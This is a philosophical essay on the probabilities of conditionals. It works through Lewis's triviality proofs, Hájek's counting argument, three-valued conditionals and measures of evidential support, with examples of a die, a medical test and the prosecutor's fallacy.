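The experiments measure how people judge conditionals, but whether those judgements are correct depends on what "if" means. When psychologists took the material conditional as the standard, they found that many people treat cases in which e is false as irrelevant, and they called this pattern the "defective truth table". Pfeifer points out that the same answers now count as competent, because the standard is now conditional probability. The number of people who give an answer does not show that it is correct either. In the 2007 study by Evans and colleagues, 38% of participants answered with the probability of "e and h", but researchers do not conclude that "if" means "and" for that share of the population.

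Williamson can therefore accept almost all of these results as products of the Suppositional Procedure, which he regards as a fallible heuristic. On his view, those who gave 50% for Pack 4 were wrong by 45 points. The shift over repeated trials is harder for him to explain. Nothing about the dice was hidden in the experiments by Fugard and colleagues, so participants had all they needed to notice a mistake, yet practice moved them towards P(h|e) rather than P(e ⊃ h). People with higher cognitive ability also preferred P(h|e). Williamson could answer that practice and ability make people better at applying the heuristic without giving them any reason to doubt it. That is possible, but then it is hard to say what behavioural evidence could count against the equivalence thesis.

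Another reply is that the "if" in "How probable is it that if the card is yellow, it has a circle?" may only restrict which cards the listener considers, as the "if" in "How often does it rain if the wind is from the west?" restricts which days. The correct answer would then be P(h|e), whatever a conditional means when it stands alone. This may explain some of the answers. But Oberauer and Wilhelm presented the conditional as a separate statement and asked how likely it was to be true, and about half of the people in their survey still gave the conditional probability.

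Jackson can say that participants rated whether the conditional was proper to assert, which on his account depends on P(h|e), and not whether it was true. Questions about truth alone would then be a fairer test. In a 2010 experiment by Politzer, Over and Baratgin, more than half of the participants judged the conditional neither true nor false when e was false, and 28% judged it false. *Understanding Conditionals in the East* describes these results and replicates the experiment with East Asian participants. Under the equivalence thesis, the conditional is true whenever e is false. Skovgaard Olsen reviews a 2013 experiment by Baratgin, Over and Politzer with black and white chips, in which 13.9% of participants judged truth and falsity by the table for e ⊃ h. That share is far larger than in the probability tasks, but smaller than the 35.6% who treated "if" as "and".

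## A die, and why no other proposition does better

Suppose a fair die is thrown once, and let e be "the throw is even" and h be "the throw is a six". Then P(h|e) is 1/3 and P(e ⊃ h) is 2/3. Anyone who thinks 1/3 is the right degree of confidence in "if it's even, it's a six" must reject the material conditional as its meaning. Another proposition might do better if its probability always equals P(h|e).

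A proposition that means "if e, h" would have to match P(h|e) however the die is loaded. On the fair die, "the throw is a one or a six" has probability 1/3, the same as the probability of a six given an even throw. But if the die is loaded so that it never lands on one and the other five faces are equally likely, "a one or a six" has probability 1/5, while the probability of a six given an even throw is still 1/3.

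### Stalnaker's hypothesis

Stalnaker (1970), in *Probability and Conditionals*, proposed that there is such a proposition. If we write it e → h, his hypothesis is that

P(e → h) = P(h|e), whenever P(e) is not zero.

He worked out which logical rules "if" must obey to fit the equation, and they matched those of his "most similar situation" theory of when conditionals are true. If he was right, conditionals are true or false like other sentences, and being 1/3 confident of one means giving probability 1/3 to its truth. Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, calls this kind of account the "nicest explanation" of why people assert conditionals to the extent that P(h|e) is high, but argues that it cannot be correct.

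Stalnaker's truth conditions do not satisfy the equation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on indicative conditionals gives the example of drawing one straw from a hundred, of which 90 are 10 cm long, one is 11 cm and nine are 20 cm. "If it's over 10 cm, it's under 15 cm" seems 10% likely, because only one of the ten longer straws is under 15 cm. But if the straw is one of the 90, the most similar situation in which it is longer is presumably one in which it is 11 cm. The conditional is then true for those 90 straws as well as for the 11 cm one, which makes it 91% likely. Lewis had already proved that no account of similarity could make the equation hold in general.

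### Lewis's proof

David Lewis published his proof in *Probabilities of conditionals and conditional probabilities* (1976). He supposed that the hypothesis holds for every probability function that could represent someone's opinions. The encyclopedia entry *The Logic of Conditionals* gives the proof in four lines. Since e → h is a proposition, its probability divides according to whether h is true:

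(1) P(e → h) = P(e → h | h) × P(h) + P(e → h | not-h) × P(not-h).

Now suppose that someone learns h and conditionalizes. Her new probability for e → h is P(e → h | h). The hypothesis applies to her new opinions too, so this must equal her new probability for h given e:

(2) P(e → h | h) = P(h | e and h) = 1.

If she learns not-h instead, the same reasoning gives

(3) P(e → h | not-h) = P(h | e and not-h) = 0.

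Putting these values into (1) yields

(4) P(e → h) = 1 × P(h) + 0 × P(not-h) = P(h).

By the hypothesis, P(e → h) is also P(h|e), so P(h|e) = P(h). The proof assumes nothing about e and h except that e is compatible with both h and not-h. So no e could support or countersupport an h that it leaves open. On the die, line (4) gives e → h a probability of 1/6, but P(h|e) is 1/3.

Lewis called this a triviality result because the hypothesis holds only in cases too simple to matter, where no three incompatible propositions all have positive probability. A die roll is not one of these cases, because "a six", "a two or a four" and "an odd number" are incompatible and each has positive probability.

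Stalnaker considered a rule that includes lines (2) and (3), namely P(e → h | k) = P(h | e and k) for any k. He rejected it because it would make every conditional certain once someone knew its antecedent was false. That objection does not protect his hypothesis from the proof, because neither "six" nor "not a six" rules out an even throw.

### The same split for the material conditional

Suppose a friend looks at the die and says only whether it shows a six. For each report, the table gives the updated probabilities of the material conditional and of a six given an even throw.

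| Report | Probability of the report | P(e ⊃ h) afterwards | P(h\|e) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's a six" | 1/6 | 1 | 1 |
| "It's not a six" | 5/6 | 3/5 | 0 |
| Average, weighted by the probability of the report | | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Before the report | | 2/3 | 1/3 |

For any proposition, the probability before the report must equal the weighted average of the possible probabilities afterwards. After the report "not a six", five throws remain, and the three odd ones make e ⊃ h ("not even, or a six") true, so its probability is 3/5. After "a six", its probability is 1. The average is 1 × 1/6 + 3/5 × 5/6 = 2/3, which is its probability before the report. Line (3) of the proof fails for e ⊃ h because it requires a probability of 0 after "not a six". P(h|e) is 0 after that report, so e ⊃ h cannot match it.

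Conditional probabilities do average correctly if the weights are also conditional on e. Given an even throw, the probability of a six is 1/3 and the probability of another number is 2/3, so the average is 1 × 1/3 + 0 × 2/3 = 1/3. Line (1) uses the weights 1/6 and 5/6, which are probabilities over all throws, including odd ones.

### What Lewis assumed, and who rejects it

The proof assumes that e → h is the same proposition before and after she learns about h. It also assumes that she learns by conditionalizing, that the hypothesis still holds for her new opinions, and that e → h obeys the ordinary laws of probability.

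Stalnaker (1975) and Van Fraassen (1976) let the proposition vary with the speaker's or thinker's state of belief. Lewis grants that his proofs do not apply to this view. But Stalnaker proved that, for his conditional, the equation cannot hold for all propositions even within a single state of belief. If it holds for e and h, it fails for certain propositions built from e, h and e → h.

Other critics doubted that people's opinions change in the ways the proof requires. One complaint was that "not a six" is too unspecific to be anyone's total evidence. Lewis accepted this and gave a new proof for someone who will learn exactly one of several incompatible propositions. Suppose the friend will call out "low" (one or two), "middle" (three or four) or "high" (five or six). For this example only, let e be "the throw is not a one" and h "the throw is high". P(h|e) is 2/5. The conditional would have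 probability 1 after "high" and 0 after "low" or "middle". The average over the three equally likely calls is 1/3, not 2/5, so the equation fails again.

Anthony Appiah objected that a reasonable person never becomes completely certain of her evidence, since she may have misread it. Lewis thought that an ideally rational agent would become certain, because if he reserved some probability for mistakes he never makes, anyone could take his money by selling him insurance against them. But Lewis agreed that ordinary people should be more cautious, so he gave a proof for Jeffrey conditioning, in which the evidence changes the probability of h without making it 0 or 1. The table gives an example in which the probability of a six rises and the other five faces stay as likely as each other.

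| P(six) | P(e ⊃ h) | P(h\|e) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 1/2 | 0.800 | 0.714 |
| 5/6 | 0.933 | 0.926 |

Under Jeffrey conditioning, equal shifts of probability towards "six" change the probability of any given proposition by equal amounts. The probability of the material conditional rises by 0.133 each time. P(h|e) rises by 0.381 and then by 0.212, so no proposition's probability can match both increases.

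One could still reverse the argument, as Wayne Davis did in discussion with Lewis, and say that the equation is so compelling that belief must not change in any of these ways. Lewis replied that giving up the equation means losing only one explanation of how people use conditionals, and that he now preferred Jackson's. Fitelson (2019), in *How to model the probabilities of conditionals*, argues that the proofs support rejecting the equation only if one demands too much of a rational requirement on degrees of belief, and that Lewis himself later abandoned that demand in other contexts.

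### Hájek's counting argument

In 1989 Alan Hájek gave an argument that involves no learning. On the fair die, the probability of a six given that the throw is not a one is 1/5. A proposition about the throw is true for some number of the six outcomes, so its probability is a whole number of sixths and cannot be 1/5.

A proposition about the throw can have one of seven probabilities, from 0/6 to 6/6. A conditional probability can have one of thirteen, because the antecedent may leave anything from one to six outcomes. Six of those thirteen values match no proposition: 1/5, 1/4, 2/5, 3/5, 3/4 and 4/5. Hájek proved that there are always more conditional than unconditional values when the number of possibilities is finite and at least three have positive probability.

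Letting "if e, h" express different propositions in different states of belief does not help, because this example involves only one state of belief, and no proposition available there has a probability equal to the conditional probability of h given e. The argument assumes that the conditional is about this one throw. Someone who thinks it also concerns what would have happened on other throws can add possibilities, which allows propositions to have other probabilities.

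### Two propositions instead of one

In the encyclopedia entry, Edgington gives another argument that better explains why the search fails. Any candidate proposition X either follows from e ⊃ h or does not.

Suppose X follows from the material conditional. On the die, X must then be true for one, three, five and six, so its probability is at least 2/3, which is too high because P(h|e) is 1/3. Now suppose X does not follow. Then it is false for at least one of those four throws, say three. If the die is loaded so that only a three or a six can come up, P(h|e) is 1 because six is the only possible even throw, but X is less than certain because a three would make it false. If X is instead false for a six, the die can be loaded so that it always lands on six, and then P(h|e) is 1 while X is certainly false.

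Edgington concludes that believing "if e, h" to some degree is not believing any proposition to that degree. A conditional judgement involves two propositions, one supposed and the other judged under that supposition, and they do not combine into a third. She supports this with other uses of "if". A doctor tells a nurse, "If the patient is still alive in the morning, change the dressing." If that were an order to make the material conditional true, a nurse who killed the patient overnight would have carried it out. A defender of the material conditional can reply that everyone understands killing the patient to be an unreasonable way of obeying. Edgington finds this reply rather strained, and she seems right, since the nurse has not obeyed at all.

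Ciardelli and Ommundsen, in *Probabilities of conditionals*, add an argument that does not depend on probabilities. Alice, Bea and Carla each draw a marble from an urn that holds one red, one blue and one yellow marble. Alice draws red, Bea draws blue and Carla draws yellow, and each sees only her own marble. Somebody says, "If Carla did not draw yellow, she drew blue." Alice accepts this, because she knows that Carla doesn't have red. Bea rejects it, because she knows that Carla doesn't have blue. If they were judging the same proposition, it would have to be true in every possibility that Alice leaves open and false in every possibility that Bea leaves open. Both women leave open the actual situation, so the proposition would have to be both true and false there, which is impossible.

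A supporter of the equivalence thesis will answer that Bea is wrong, because Carla did draw yellow and so the material conditional is true. Williamson can explain Bea's mistake as a result of the Suppositional Procedure. The familiar drawback is that Bea rejects a truth despite reasoning faultlessly from what she knows.

### Gibbard's collapse proof

Conditionals inside other conditionals raise a separate problem. "If it's even, then if it's below four, it's a two" seems to mean the same as "If it's even and below four, it's a two". The general rule, which Vann McGee called Import-Export, makes "if a, then if b, c" equivalent to "if a and b, then c". In 1981 Allan Gibbard proved that if "if" expresses a proposition and obeys this rule, it can only be ⊃.

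1. By Import-Export, "if e ⊃ h, then if e, h" is equivalent to "if e ⊃ h and e, then h".
2. The antecedent of the second sentence entails its consequent, so that sentence is a logical truth. The first sentence must then be a logical truth too.
3. Any "if a, b" entails a ⊃ b, because no conditional is true when its antecedent is true and its consequent false. Applied to the first sentence, this makes (e ⊃ h) ⊃ (if e, h) a logical truth.
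4. So e ⊃ h entails "if e, h". Since "if e, h" also entails e ⊃ h, the two are true in exactly the same cases.

A defender of the material conditional can welcome this result, and Edgington can accept it too, since she denies that "if e, h" is a proposition. Stalnaker avoids it by rejecting Import-Export, but that rejection has odd consequences. Before the 1980 American election, Ronald Reagan was the favourite, the Democrat Jimmy Carter was well behind, and John Anderson, the only other Republican in the race, had practically no chance. "If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will" sounds undeniable. On Stalnaker's theory it is almost certainly false, because the most similar situation in which a Republican wins is one in which Reagan wins, and of the situations in which Reagan loses, the one most similar to that is one in which Carter wins.

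McGee used the election as a counterexample to modus ponens. A voter could be certain of the nested conditional and 90% sure that a Republican would win, yet give almost no credence to "If Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will". The die gives the same pattern. It is certain that if the throw is odd or a six, then if it's even, it's a six. The throw is odd or a six with probability 2/3, but "if it's even, it's a six" has a probability of only 1/3. The conclusion's uncertainty of 2/3 exceeds the premises' total uncertainty of 1/3, so the inference fails Adams's test. Edgington replies that modus ponens is safe when its conclusion is a proposition, and here the conclusion is another conditional.

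### Conditionals that are void when e is false

Bruno de Finetti suggested in 1936 that a conditional has three possible values. "If e, h" is true when e and h are both true, false when e is true and h is false, and void when e is false. He took its probability to be the probability that it is true, given that it is true or false. For a fair die, "if even, six" is true for a six, false for a two or a four, and void for odd throws, so its probability is (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3. The probability of "if e, h" equals P(h|e) however the die is loaded, as long as e has nonzero probability.

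The triviality results do not apply to such a conditional, because it corresponds to two sets of outcomes, those in which it is true and those in which it has a truth value. Its probability then breaks the law behind line (1). De Finetti's rule for "and" makes a conjunction true if both parts are true, false if at least one is false, and void otherwise. So "if it's even, it's a six, and it is a six" has probability 1/6, and "if it's even, it's a six, and it isn't a six" has probability 0. Under that law, the two should add up to the conditional's probability, 1/3, but they don't, because the first conjunction is false when the throw is odd, whereas the conditional is void.

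Lewis once held a similar view. Schwarz, in *Lewis 1969 on the probability of conditionals*, discusses a passage from an abandoned textbook in which Lewis gave "if e, h" the truth conditions of e ⊃ h together with a "presupposition" that e is true. Lewis measured its probability conditional on that presupposition, which yields P(h|e). Schwarz argues that the later triviality proofs do not refute this proposal, and suspects that Lewis dropped it partly because he saw how hard it is to say what compound sentences presuppose.

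The three-valued account has the same difficulty with compounds. Suppose a mother promises her children the beach if tomorrow is dry and the cinema if it is wet. One of the two conditionals must be void, so by de Finetti's rule their conjunction can never be true. It could be false, if somebody falls ill, so its probability is 0, even if the children are 99% sure of each conditional.

One repair is to count a conjunction as true when one part is true and the other void. But Schwarz points out that conjoining a conditional with a tautology then gives the material conditional. "The throw is between one and six, and if it's even, it's a six" would be true for every odd throw and for a six, so its probability would be 2/3.

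Another repair gives the conditional the value P(h|e) when e is false. On the die, its value is then 1 for a six, 0 for a two or a four, and 1/3 for an odd throw, and the average is 1/6 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/3. But this repair too goes wrong for some conjunctions. Suppose a prize is in exactly one of two urns, and someone will choose one. The conditional "if she chooses the left urn, she gets the prize" has probability 1/2, and so does the matching conditional about the right urn. The two conditionals cannot both be right, so their conjunction should have probability 0, but the rule multiplies the two probabilities and gives 1/4.

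### Throwing until the number is even

Researchers have also built "conditional event algebras", which extend the usual "and", "or" and "not" to conditional events. De Finetti's three values are the basis of one family. Another, which goes back to Van Fraassen's response to Lewis, uses imaginary repetitions. Keep throwing the die until an even number comes up, and count "if it's even, it's a six" as true if that number is a six. A six may come at once, or after one odd throw, or after two, and so on. The probability is

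1/6 + (1/2 × 1/6) + (1/4 × 1/6) + … = 1/3.

This is an ordinary proposition about an endless sequence of throws, and it obeys the laws of probability. It also answers Hájek's argument, because propositions about sequences can take far more probability values than propositions about a single throw. "If it's not a one, it's a six" has probability exactly 1/5.

The equation fails once someone learns that the actual throw, the first in the sequence, is not a six. The throw is then odd with probability 3/5, and the first even number after an odd throw is a six with probability 1/3. So the proposition has probability 1/5, although P(h|e) has fallen to 0. The weighted average of its probabilities given a six and given no six is still correct, since 1 × 1/6 + 1/5 × 5/6 = 1/3. Lewis's proof fails for this proposition at line (3), as it does for the material conditional, but the probability there is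 1/5 instead of 3/5.

Restoring the match requires changing how beliefs in conditionals respond to evidence. Richard Bradley's 2012 theory represents a conditional by pairs of possibilities, the actual one and the one that would be actual if e were true. It requires the conditional to be as probable given e as given not-e. Someone who learns that the throw is not a six must then assign the conditional a probability of 0. Edgington notes that Andrew Bacon, Justin Khoo, and Simon Goldstein with Paolo Santorio have developed similar theories, and she regards the convergence as significant. In most of these theories, conditionals are not ordinary propositions, and beliefs in them do not change by conditionalizing.

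### Ciardelli and Ommundsen's update of Adams

Ciardelli and Ommundsen use a die to ask which assumption fails. A fair die has landed out of sight. "If it was low, it was a two", where "low" means one, two or three, has probability 1/3. Given that the throw was even, the same conditional is certain, because two is the only low even number. But an even throw had probability 1/2, so learning of it can at most double the probability of a proposition, which would take 1/3 no higher than 2/3. They take this as evidence that the probabilities of conditionals break the standard laws, and see no reason to give up the match with P(h|e) or Import-Export.

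Ciardelli and Ommundsen also use the example against the view that a conditional expresses different propositions in different states of belief. Suppose we overhear Alice guess, "If it was low, it was a two." The probability that she is right seems to be 1/3, and 1 given an even throw. Both judgements are about what Alice said, which our later supposition cannot change. They admit that they cannot conclusively refute a relativist who lets each listener assign her words a different proposition at each moment.

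Their account keeps ordinary probability theory for propositions. A state of belief is a set of possibilities with weights that add up to 1. The clause "if e" removes the possibilities in which e is false and rescales the rest, and the listener then judges h in what remains. Adams had defined the probability of a simple conditional, but his theory gave no meaning to the probability of a conditional *given* something else. In this account, the given information restricts the possibilities a second time. If Bob guesses, "If the throw was four or more, it was a six," the probability that he is right given an even throw is 1/2, because only four and six remain.

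Lewis asked why anyone should call these numbers probabilities if they break the laws of probability. Ciardelli and Ommundsen reply that people had a notion of probability before mathematicians gave it axioms, and that a theory of how likely people find conditionals is a theory of that notion. The laws fail even for some simple conjunctions of conditionals. "If it was even it was a two, and if it was odd it was a one or a three" seems to amount to "it was low", which has probability 1/2, more than the 1/3 probability of its first half. Ciardelli and Ommundsen do not yet have a full account of such compounds.

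Their diagnosis also explains a supposed counterexample to the equation. Somebody has picked one of two boxes at random and drawn a ticket from it. Each box held 100 tickets. Box 1 had 90 red tickets, 81 of them with a dot, and Box 2 had ten red tickets, one of them with a dot. The probability that if the ticket was red, it had a dot is 0.82, because the 100 red tickets were equally likely to be drawn and 82 of them had a dot. The supposed counterexample comes from averaging the answers for the two boxes, 9/10 and 1/10, with equal weights because the boxes were equally likely to be picked, which gives 1/2. Like line (1) of Lewis's proof, this calculation weights each case by its probability before the supposition. Given a red ticket, the correct weights are 0.9 and 0.1, which give 0.82.

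## A medical test, and the material conditional as a measure of support

A doctor may sum up a medical test with a conditional: "If the result is positive, the patient has the disease." If this means e ⊃ h, one might use P(e ⊃ h) to measure how strongly a positive result supports the diagnosis. Gheorghiu comes close to this idea when he argues that diagnostic tests routinely rely on the material conditional, because we detect one thing to infer another that it need not cause. He does not assign degrees, but they are needed because most tests sometimes err.

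Suppose one person in 100 has a disease. A test detects 90% of cases and gives a false positive in 9% of healthy people. Let e be "the result is positive" and h be "the patient has the disease". The table shows the expected counts among 10,000 people.

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Healthy | 891 | 9,009 | 9,900 |
| Total | 981 | 9,019 | 10,000 |

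The material conditional is false only of the 891 healthy people who test positive, so P(e ⊃ h) is 1 − 0.0891, or 0.911. Of the 981 people who test positive, 90 have the disease, so P(h|e) is 0.092. The prior probability of the disease is 0.01, so a positive result makes the disease about nine times as probable but still leaves it improbable. P(e ⊃ h) measures neither the increase nor the resulting probability.

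### Why 0.911 is close to the true-negative rate

The test gives the right answer to 91% of healthy people, and it is no accident that P(e ⊃ h) is almost the same. The conditional e ⊃ h is false only when e is true and h is false. So is not-h ⊃ not-e, "if the patient is healthy, the result is negative". Swapping and negating the two parts in this way is called contraposition, and for the material conditional it yields the same proposition. The earlier formula for a weighted average of 1 and a conditional probability therefore applies to the contraposed version too:

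P(e ⊃ h) = P(h) + P(not-h) × P(not-e|not-h) = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.91 = 0.911.

Because the disease is rare, the score depends almost entirely on the true-negative rate. The formula does not include the test's ability to detect the disease. A test that gave a positive result to 9% of healthy people and to no sick people would also score 0.911, although a positive result would then prove that the patient was healthy.

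Contraposition does change a conditional probability. All three numbers fall short of 1 because of the same 891 people, but the shortfall is 891 divided by a different total in each case.

| Quantity | The 891 false positives as a share of | Shortfall | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(e ⊃ h) | all 10,000 people | 0.089 | 0.911 |
| P(not-e\|not-h) | the 9,900 healthy people | 0.090 | 0.910 |
| P(h\|e) | the 981 people who test positive | 0.908 | 0.092 |

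Healthy people make up almost the whole population, so the first two shares are nearly equal. Few people test positive, and most of those who do are healthy.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

The prosecutor's fallacy is the similar mistake of confusing the probability that an innocent person would match the evidence with the probability that a person who matches is innocent. Suppose any of a million people could have left a trace at a crime scene, and the trace is certain to match the culprit but matches only one innocent person in 10,000. About 100 innocent people will match along with the culprit. If the defendant matches and nothing else points to him, the probability that he is guilty is about 1/101, or 1%. A prosecutor who commits the fallacy tells the jury that the chance of his innocence is one in 10,000.

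The material conditional offers a plausible-looking route to the prosecutor's figure:

1. An innocent person fails to match with probability 0.9999.
2. The probability of a material conditional is never lower than the conditional probability, so "innocent ⊃ no match" is at least 0.9999 probable.
3. By contraposition, so is "match ⊃ guilty".
4. The defendant matches, so he is guilty with probability 0.9999.

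The first three steps are correct. The fourth uses a probability from before the match was known. Learning of the match lowers the probability of "match ⊃ guilty" to about 0.01, just as a positive test result lowers the probability of e ⊃ h from 0.911 to 0.092. On the suppositional view, the argument already fails at step 3, because P(no match | innocent) is 0.9999 and P(guilty | match) is 0.01.

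A defender of the material conditional can fairly say that the mistake is in step 4, not in her reading of "if". But she then has to accept that 0.9999 does not measure how strongly the match supports guilt, which was the number's purpose in the proposal. The match is still evidence of guilt, since it raises the probability from one in a million to about one in a hundred.

### Irrelevant and contrary evidence

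The proposal also gives high scores to findings that do not support the diagnosis. Let e be "the patient was born on a Tuesday", which has probability 1/7 and no bearing on the disease. The material conditional is false only for healthy people born on a Tuesday, so its probability is 1 − 1/7 × 0.99, or about 0.86, which is not far below the score of a positive test.

Let e be a finding that occurs in one person in 1,000 and rules the disease out. The material conditional "if e, then disease" is false whenever the finding occurs and true otherwise, so its probability is 0.999. Evidence that refutes the diagnosis therefore scores higher than a positive result on the test designed to detect the disease. A negative result, which is much weaker evidence against the diagnosis, scores only 0.099 because it is common. The scores mostly reflect how rare the evidence is.

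Raising the threshold for support would not help, since a finding that refutes the hypothesis but occurs in only one person in a million would still score 0.999999. Choosing the hypothesis with the higher score would not help either. As with Sue and the job offer, conditionals with opposite consequents can both have high probabilities, and here "positive ⊃ healthy" has probability 0.991, more than "positive ⊃ disease".

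### Comparing the material conditional with what chance would give

There is a way to repair the measure. If e and h were independent, the probability of "e and not-h" would be P(e)P(not-h), and the material conditional would have probability 1 − P(e)P(not-h). Its actual probability is 1 − P(e)P(not-h|e). Subtracting the first from the second gives

P(e ⊃ h) − [1 − P(e)P(not-h)] = P(e) × [P(not-h) − P(not-h|e)].

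The probability that not-h loses when e comes in is the probability that h gains, so the right-hand side can be rewritten:

**excess = P(e) × [P(h|e) − P(h)].**

If P(e) is not zero, the excess is positive exactly when e raises the probability of h. So e supports h, in the sense of raising its probability, exactly when P(e ⊃ h) is greater than 1 − P(e)P(not-h).

| Finding | P(e ⊃ h) | Value if e were irrelevant | Excess | P(h\|e) |
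|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 0.91090 | 0.90288 | +0.00802 | 0.092 |
| Negative test | 0.09910 | 0.10712 | −0.00802 | 0.001 |
| Born on a Tuesday | 0.85857 | 0.85857 | 0 | 0.010 |
| One-in-1,000 finding that rules the disease out | 0.99900 | 0.99901 | −0.00001 | 0 |
| One-in-1,000 finding that proves the disease | 1.00000 | 0.99901 | +0.00099 | 1 |

The corrected measure gets the direction of support right in every row. A defender can now correctly say that e supports h when e ⊃ h is more probable than it would be if e and h were independent.

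But with this repair, P(e ⊃ h) no longer measures support by itself, because 0.911 indicates support for one finding and 0.999 indicates the opposite for another. Interpreting it requires P(e) and P(h) as well, and anyone who has all three can calculate P(h|e). The repair also doesn't depend on the material conditional. The probability of the conjunction "e and h" exceeds its value under independence, P(e)P(h), by the same amount, although nobody proposes to measure support by the probability of a conjunction.

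The size of the excess is a poor measure of support too. The last finding in the table proves that the patient has the disease, but its excess is about an eighth of the positive test's because so few people show it. Dividing the excess by P(e) removes this distortion and gives P(h|e) − P(h), the increase in the probability of h, which can be calculated without the material conditional.

### Support as a high posterior or as an increase

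Most writers on the philosophy of science distinguish the two senses of support introduced earlier, a high posterior probability and an increase in probability. In *Probability and Inductive Logic*, Eagle (2023) uses both. He measures the overall support for a hypothesis by its probability given the total evidence, and treats confirmation by a particular piece of evidence as an increase in its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on inductive logic also uses "degree of support" for the posterior. Eagle considers whether the support of h given e could be the support of some conditional proposition, but finds this hard to defend because of Lewis's triviality result.

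On the usual account, a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis when it raises the hypothesis's probability, because a high posterior alone is not enough for support. The probability that a patient is healthy, given that she was born on a Tuesday, is 0.99, but the day of her birth is no evidence of her health.

Eagle illustrates the account with Charles Babbage's 1827 examination of printed tables of logarithms. Babbage found the same six errors in all but two of the tables and concluded that the tables with the errors had a common source. Shared errors were to be expected if the printers had copied, but six identical mistakes would have been an extraordinary coincidence if they had worked independently. Each further shared error makes the evidence less probable if the printers worked independently, and so raises the probability that they copied.

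Measuring support as an increase in probability has a problem once the evidence is known. When the patient has her positive result, P(e) is 1 and the probability of the disease is already 0.092. Conditioning on e again changes nothing, so the increase is zero, and so is the excess of the material conditional. Clark Glymour named this the problem of old evidence. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for more than half a century when Einstein argued in 1915 that his theory explained it, yet the anomaly clearly supported the theory. The best argument for the material conditional is that its probability equals P(h|e) when e is certain, but in that case neither number, taken alone, reflects what e contributed.

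One answer, from Colin Howson, is to delete e from what one knows and ask how much adding it back would raise the probability of h. Eagle objects that this fails for a generalization with many similar instances, because deleting one leaves many others, so each would appear to confirm nothing. He proposes judging support against background evidence that depends on the context and may leave out more than e. For the patient, the sensible background is what her doctor knew before the test, which gives the increase from 0.01 to 0.092.

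The philosopher Peter Achinstein rejects this account. He holds that evidence for a hypothesis must be a good reason to believe it, and a positive result that leaves the probability of disease at 0.092 is not. *Is Evidential Support the Same as Increase-in-Probability?* (Tokhadze, 2022) discusses one of his examples. John holds 100 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery, and Bill holds one. Before the draw, somebody destroys all the other tickets. Bill's chance rises from 0.1% to about 1%, and John's from 10% to about 99%. Achinstein says that this is evidence that John won, but not that Bill did. The standard reply is that he has confused the two senses of support, since an increase in probability was never meant to be a sufficient reason for belief. This reply seems fair for the medical test, because doctors who order a second test after a positive result treat the first as evidence without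 believing the diagnosis.

### Support as a comparison with rival hypotheses

Tokhadze agrees with Achinstein about the lottery, but for a different reason. He thinks evidence supports a hypothesis only if it confirms that hypothesis more than it confirms any alternative. In his main example, a patient has one of three diseases, which are equally probable at first. Her X-ray images have a probability of 0.99 given the first disease, 0.6 given the second and 0.03 given the third. The posteriors are about 0.61, 0.37 and 0.02. The X-ray raises the probability of the second disease from 0.33 to 0.37, but Tokhadze thinks it is misleading to say that it supports the second disease when it supports the first so much better.

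Tokhadze's account needs a measure of how much evidence confirms a hypothesis, and the usual measures can disagree. In the lottery, the difference between posterior and prior is 0.89 for John and 0.009 for Bill, but the ratio of posterior to prior is 9.9 for both. In the medical test there are only two hypotheses, disease and health, and a positive result confirms only disease, so his account agrees with the simpler one on every measure.

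Followers of the statistician Richard Royall, who call themselves likelihoodists, treat support as comparative and say that e supports one hypothesis over another when e is more probable given the first than given the second. A positive result has probability 0.9 given the disease and 0.09 given health, so it favours the disease by ten to one. This ratio does not depend on how common the disease is, and a laboratory can measure it without knowing anything about the patient. That is an advantage over P(h|e) and P(e ⊃ h), which both change from one population to another.

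The ratio alone does not determine how probable the disease is. According to the encyclopedia's entry on inductive logic, it has to be multiplied by the ratio of the prior probabilities, which here comes from the disease's base rate, the share of people who have it. The prior odds are 1 to 99, so after one positive result they are 10 to 99, and P(h|e) is 0.092 as before. If the patient takes the test again, and its errors are independent of each other, a second positive result brings the odds to 100 to 99, a probability of about 0.50. A third brings them to 1,000 to 99, a probability of 0.91, which is the figure the material conditional gave before any positive result.

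Likelihoodists say whether evidence favours one hypothesis over another, not whether it supports a hypothesis outright. Eagle gives the example of a die that lands on six ten times in a row. These rolls favour the hypothesis that the die is fair over the hypothesis that it is biased towards one, although they count against both. Tokhadze thinks this makes the likelihoodist notion of support too weak, because most people would say that evidence must at least raise the probability of whatever it supports.

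### Theories that put support into "if"

The accounts so far treat support as a relation between e and h, and leave open what "if" means. Other philosophers argue that the ordinary conditional itself expresses support, so "if e, h" is a bad thing to say when e does not support h. The card experiments gave some evidence for this, since people rated conditionals lower when the antecedent was irrelevant.

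Igor Douven's version is the Evidential Support Theory described earlier, which requires P(h|e) to be above some threshold and also above P(h). It rejects "If she was born on a Tuesday, she is healthy", despite its conditional probability of 0.99. But Crupi and Iacona point out that it gives up almost every rule of logic for conditionals, including modus ponens. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, e has probability 0.91, h has probability 0.91 given e, and h is impossible without e. Then e and "if e, h" are both acceptable, but h is not, because its probability is 0.91 × 0.91, or about 0.83. They doubt that anything for which modus ponens fails should be called a conditional.

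Their own theory revives an idea that ancient writers attributed to the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, on which a conditional holds when its antecedent is incompatible with the negation of its consequent. They look for a measure of incompatibility between e and not-h that meets three demands. It must be the same in both directions, it must be 1 when e and not-h cannot both be true, and it must be 0 when e makes not-h no less probable than before. The simplest formula that qualifies is

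1 − P(e and not-h) / [P(e)P(not-h)],

or 0 when this would be negative. Putting the two terms over one denominator shows that the formula is the excess of the material conditional, divided by P(e)P(not-h). That divisor is the largest excess e could have, the one it has when it guarantees h. So Crupi and Iacona's measure is the corrected material conditional on a better scale. The rare finding that proves the disease now scores 1, and the positive test scores 0.083.

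The measure is also unchanged by contraposition. Adams rejected contraposition for ordinary conditionals, but Crupi and Iacona answer that his best counterexamples are "even if" conditionals, which do not express support. They keep modus ponens and Adams's way of testing arguments, but give up some rules that the suppositional view accepts, such as the rule that the consequent may be replaced by anything it entails. For example, in a five-candidate election where Anna is the favourite and Barbara, the only other woman, is the second favourite, "If Anna doesn't win, Barbara will" sounds reasonable because Anna's defeat makes Barbara's victory more likely. But "If Anna doesn't win, a woman will" sounds odd because Anna's defeat makes a woman's victory less likely.

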